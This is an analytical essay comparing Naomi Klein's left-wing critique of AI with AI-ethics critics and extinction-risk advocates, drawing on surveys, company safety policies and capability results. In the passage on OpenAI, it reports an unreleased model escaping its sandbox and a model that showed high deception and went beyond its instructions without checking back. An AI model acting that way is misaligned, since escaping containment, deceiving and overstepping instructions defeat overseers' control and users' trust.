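Klein then wrote about the end of the world with the writer and film-maker Astra Taylor. Their 2025 essay, *The Rise of End Times Fascism*, described the ideology of the far right as "monstrous, supremacist survivalism". They expanded it into a book, *End Times Fascism*, which came out in September 2026. The book describes an alliance of religious fundamentalists, Silicon Valley billionaires and ethnic nationalists who expect a cataclysm and believe they will be among the saved.

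Her account of AI's utopian promises has changed accordingly. In 2023 she presented them as a cover for theft. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), she connects them to an old story in which a golden city rises out of the worst possible events. She says Altman is telling this story when he talks of summoning a "digital god". In her account, the story excuses covering the world with data centres and accelerating the climate crisis, and people who believe it stop fearing what they ought to fear.

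Klein told Irfan and Ferber in *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor*, an October 2026 *Prospect* interview, that the world faces "real planetary-scale risks" that the fascists of the early twentieth century could not have imagined, and she named nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. She had already spoken of "planetary scale, existential risk" on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. This goes further than the 2023 essay and is hard to reconcile with the view that catastrophic risk from AI is only hype. But she did not say in the *Prospect* passage how AI endangers the planet. It could be through machines that escape control, as Hinton fears, or through energy use, war and the people who own the machines. From the rest of her argument, she seems to mean the owners. In *When the Bubble Bursts*, she told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that resistance to AI is "really a resistance to oligarch power".

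Taylor has been more direct about the executives' warnings. In Alvarez's *They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them* (2026), her example of the new fascism is technology executives who say there is a 10% or 25% chance that their tools will destroy humanity. This doesn't distinguish people who fear a catastrophe from people who welcome one. Someone who puts the risk at 25% and keeps building may be reckless, but doesn't necessarily want a catastrophe.

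| | AI ethics critics | Extinction warnings | Klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main danger** | Discrimination, exploitation and misplaced trust, now | Human extinction or loss of control | Dispossession and climate damage; since 2025, also an elite that accepts collapse |
| **Its cause** | Companies that deploy systems without answering for them | Systems more intelligent than people, which nobody knows how to control | Capitalism and concentrated wealth |
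| **View of present systems** | Text predictors without understanding | For Hinton, systems that already understand | Oversold and often faulty; useful if small and carefully made |
| **Remedy** | Transparency, accountability, labour protection | A pause, or far more work on control | Public investment, local resistance, a different economy |
| **View of executives' warnings** | Hype that distracts | Justified | Little in 2023; Taylor now calls them a symptom of fascism |

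### Lovely's attempt to join the arguments

In January 2024, the socialist magazine *Jacobin* published *Can Humanity Survive AI?* as the cover story of its winter issue. In it, the journalist Garrison Lovely tried to combine the left's criticism of capitalism with the fear of extinction. The article begins with people who seem to welcome the end of humanity. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that humanity should not resist succession. Klein and Taylor's thesis fits these two much better than it fits Hinton.

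In the extracts in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely argues that the profit motive makes the technical danger worse. Employers dream of an artificial worker that needs no wages or breaks and can't join a union, so companies will put most of their money into making AI more capable and independent. Lovely responds to the common claim that someone could just unplug a dangerous system by saying that it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence by then, and that corporations are already good at continuing to do risky things. Lovely's friends on the left like to say that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, meaning a powerful system that pursues a goal at the expense of everything else. Lovely accepts the comparison but doesn't find it reassuring.

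Lovely therefore thinks socialists are giving up their say in decisions about AI by not taking future systems seriously. In Lovely's view, the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms obscures a more important one over whether AI should serve profit or people.

This answers one of the ethics critics' complaints by holding identifiable companies and investors responsible for the extinction risk. It also lets Klein take the risk seriously without trusting the executives who talk about it. But it won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Bender does, that these systems understand nothing. Nor would changing who owns AI solve the problem that worries Hinton, since a public laboratory that built something more intelligent than people would also have to know how to control it. Ownership would affect how much pressure there was to build it before anyone knew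 how to control it, though.

Lovely has since written a book, *Obsolete*, about the race to replace human workers and how to stop it. *Jacobin* reviewed it in September 2026 under the title *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*

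## Where the positions part, and the evidence since 2023

Klein, the AI ethics critics and the people who warn of extinction disagree about values, about the future and about matters of fact. The evidence on some of the factual questions is much better now than it was in 2023.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument spread quickly in 2023. In an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bender and Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

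The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms relies on unstated steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment in AI need not mean less work on its faults. The paper gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives distract people by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation, which they could do without mentioning extinction.

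Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument about public opinion. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups. Participants rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

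These are the main effects of reading the extinction headlines:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
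| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. By that standard, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Participants in the June study also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

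One result suggests the opposite. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June study did not reproduce this, so it may well have been chance, but the paper's title claims a little more than its data support.

The experiments also leave out much of what the ethics critics were worried about. Participants read only five headlines, far less than people see in years of news coverage. They could also give every harm a nine, while parliamentary committees have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about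 AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Someone could test the institutional version by comparing how legislatures and funders divided their time and money before and after the spring of 2023, ideally in countries where the extinction warnings got different amounts of attention. The White House and Downing Street both discussed existential risk before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but that doesn't show what, if anything, this attention displaced.

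Extinction may not especially grip the general public anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about it have not produced lasting mobilization, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for campaigning and policy organizations, so they have a practical interest in what moves people.

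### Do executives' warnings serve their companies?

Bender suspected in 2023 that frightening forecasts help to sell the product. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about the Luddites, made a related charge in 2026, quoted in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. He said the industry was running a hype campaign to raise the value of AI companies before they sold shares to the public. Merchant meant hype in general, but a claim that a product could destroy the world also implies to investors that it is powerful.

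Anthropic is a good test case because it presents itself as the company that takes safety seriously. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. It described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if necessary. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

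Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more forgiving. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, and they had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk, although it will mostly be assessing itself. Their most telling criticism is that if no company can stop alone, as Anthropic argues, it should be pressing harder for rules that bind everyone.

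OpenAI has recently shown more restraint. In August 2026 it paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI would have had little reason to give up a launch if its talk of danger were purely advertising.

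This is still fairly weak evidence about motives, because a model that deceives its users is also a bad product. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure over misuse of their models. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

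People who warn of extinction have become some of the companies' harshest critics. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it online on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the center also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

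This is close to Bender's argument about hype, but it comes from people who think the danger is real. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed alongside the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideologies of Silicon Valley. Klein, Bender and Gebru were not listed on the site at its launch. Some signatories had commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI and now runs another firm. The list passed 1,000 names within a week, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the share sale still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

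Even proof of a selfish motive would not make the warnings false. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglary, but that doesn't show how common burglary is. The speaker's interest is a reason to give their word less weight and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. The content of the statement also matters, because an admission that a finished model deceives people is much harder to use as advertising than a statement that the next model may be dangerously powerful.

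Lobbying records would be better evidence of sincerity than speeches. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor. If they mean it, they should support binding rules that would slow their own companies, including when a legislature is about to vote.

### Can the systems do what the companies promised?

People who call the promises of AI empty may mean that the systems cannot do what their makers say, or that the gains will not reach most people. Klein's 2023 essay relied mainly on the second claim, but critics of AI often treat them as the same claim.

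The first claim has held up poorly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The 2025 score was therefore not a lasting limit, although Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on most projects.

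On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but "glitchy code" is no longer a good description of what such systems can do.

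None of this strictly refutes Bender, who thinks such systems cannot learn meaning even in principle, because no test score can contradict a claim of that kind. For the same reason, the claim is a poor guide to what the systems will be unable to do.

The proof doesn't support the promise about climate change either. Klein objected that governments already know how to cut emissions and choose not to, and greater mathematical ability does not change that choice.

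### Is the left "missing out"?

In February 2026 these questions about ability became a dispute within the left. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that left-wing intellectuals have decided that language models merely complete sentences, and so have stopped thinking about what more capable ones might do. Kagan-Kans traces this view largely to Bender and finds it in magazines such as *The Nation* and in Cory Doctorow, who called AI "just a word guessing program". The magazine *N+1* predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out. Kagan-Kans does not mention Klein.

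Kagan-Kans compares the argument that AI "only predicts the next word" to one that conservatives used to make about the climate, that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere and so is too scarce to matter. The climate argument leaves out how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, much as the next-word argument leaves out what a system has to learn in order to predict well. Newer training methods also reward good answers and step-by-step reasoning, so next-word prediction may no longer be a full description.

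Kagan-Kans also finds a contradiction in the claim, made by Doctorow and in Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, that bosses are trying to replace workers with AI that can't do the work. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because managers can act on a promise that turns out to be false. Introducing an interview with Merchant in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Hayes similarly says that a technology can transform society without working especially well.

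Merchant replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Polls show that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions have often successfully opposed data centres, and the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly to limit its use. Merchant gives much of the credit to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on work, its energy use and its use of people's work without consent. But this mostly doesn't address whether the left describes the technology accurately, since a movement can win over the public with an inaccurate description. Merchant's own description is more moderate than the one Kagan-Kans attacks. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant said there was little dispute that AI can write code.

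Gita Jackson, writing for Aftermath, defended the description itself and argued that doing simple mathematics billions of times does not make it less simple. Jackson pointed out that chatbots often miscount the letters "r" in "strawberry", but this reveals little about systems that now help to prove famous conjectures. Jackson argued much more convincingly that leftists judge a technology by whether it improves their lives and livelihoods, and that so far AI has not done so for anyone who does not stand to get rich from it.

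Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans in a reply titled *The Critics are Right*. But Bracy thinks it hardly matters politically whether AI is about to match human intelligence, because AI is already changing society. In Bracy's view, the left talks about corporate power and algorithmic bias, while the right talks about children, relationships and what it means to be human. Bracy had recently attended a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and was surprised to agree with religious leaders and right-leaning influencers about how to govern AI.

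Others doubt that the left needs to hurry. The writer Freddie deBoer argued that nobody will need to draw attention to a really big change when it arrives. A columnist replied in *The left need sharper AI politics*, in The New York Times, that the change might come suddenly rather than gradually, so it is worth thinking about in advance. The 2026 results favour the columnist's view. They undermine political programmes that need AI to fail, but not those about who owns it and who is paid.

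### Who has gained so far?

The evidence on the distribution of gains is thinner but more favorable to Klein. AI systems have improved much faster than most companies' results. Klein said in the 2026 AI Now Institute interview that businesses were not getting the promised efficiencies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* gives that remark some support, because the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI at all, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

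Klein went further and said that "there is no market for what they have just built". This is harder to defend, because Kagan-Kans reports that AI laboratories' revenues have been growing five- to tenfold a year. Her narrower point was that individuals enjoy ChatGPT but would not pay what it costs to run. Revenue growth alone doesn't show whether she was right about that, because a company can sell more and more at a loss. But Epoch AI estimates, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A price too low to cover the cost of running today's chatbot could soon be profitable, unless companies keep replacing it with chatbots that cost more to run.

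Klein's description of the products as "faulty" was fairer when she gave the interview than it is now, though its fairness also depends on which fault she means. She says governments buy the technology for fear of being left behind, whereas Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Transformer that the left should ask how to use it to expand public services. Comparing the cost and quality of particular services before and after a government bought AI would help show who is right.

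Some people in the fields AI has changed fastest expect it to leave them worse off. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff report a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, about 70% of whom said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. These are expectations, not job losses. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so its owners have already done very well, while most businesses have yet to see gains from AI. Several years of data on wages and employment in the most exposed occupations would test Klein's forecast much better than either figure.

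Klein's arguments about ownership and the climate both apply to data centres. She told the AI Now Institute that Elon Musk, once the world's best-known green entrepreneur, had decided to power the chatbot Grok with methane. In Canada, she said, politicians were discussing data centres as a use for liquefied gas that Asian buyers now wanted less. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember who ran for Congress on AI regulation, told Transformer about a similar incentive to use fossil fuels. He said investors have almost unlimited money for the electricity grid, but can get approval to buy power from old coal or oil plants faster than they can connect a renewable source.

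Bores thinks better rules could turn that money into a cleaner grid. Klein thinks the world lacks the resources to both leave fossil fuels and build ever more data centres, and must choose between them. Their examples show why a company might choose fossil fuels, but not how much carbon dioxide results. Working that out would mean counting the emissions from power plants that would have closed, or never opened, without the demand from AI, and subtracting any emissions AI prevents elsewhere.
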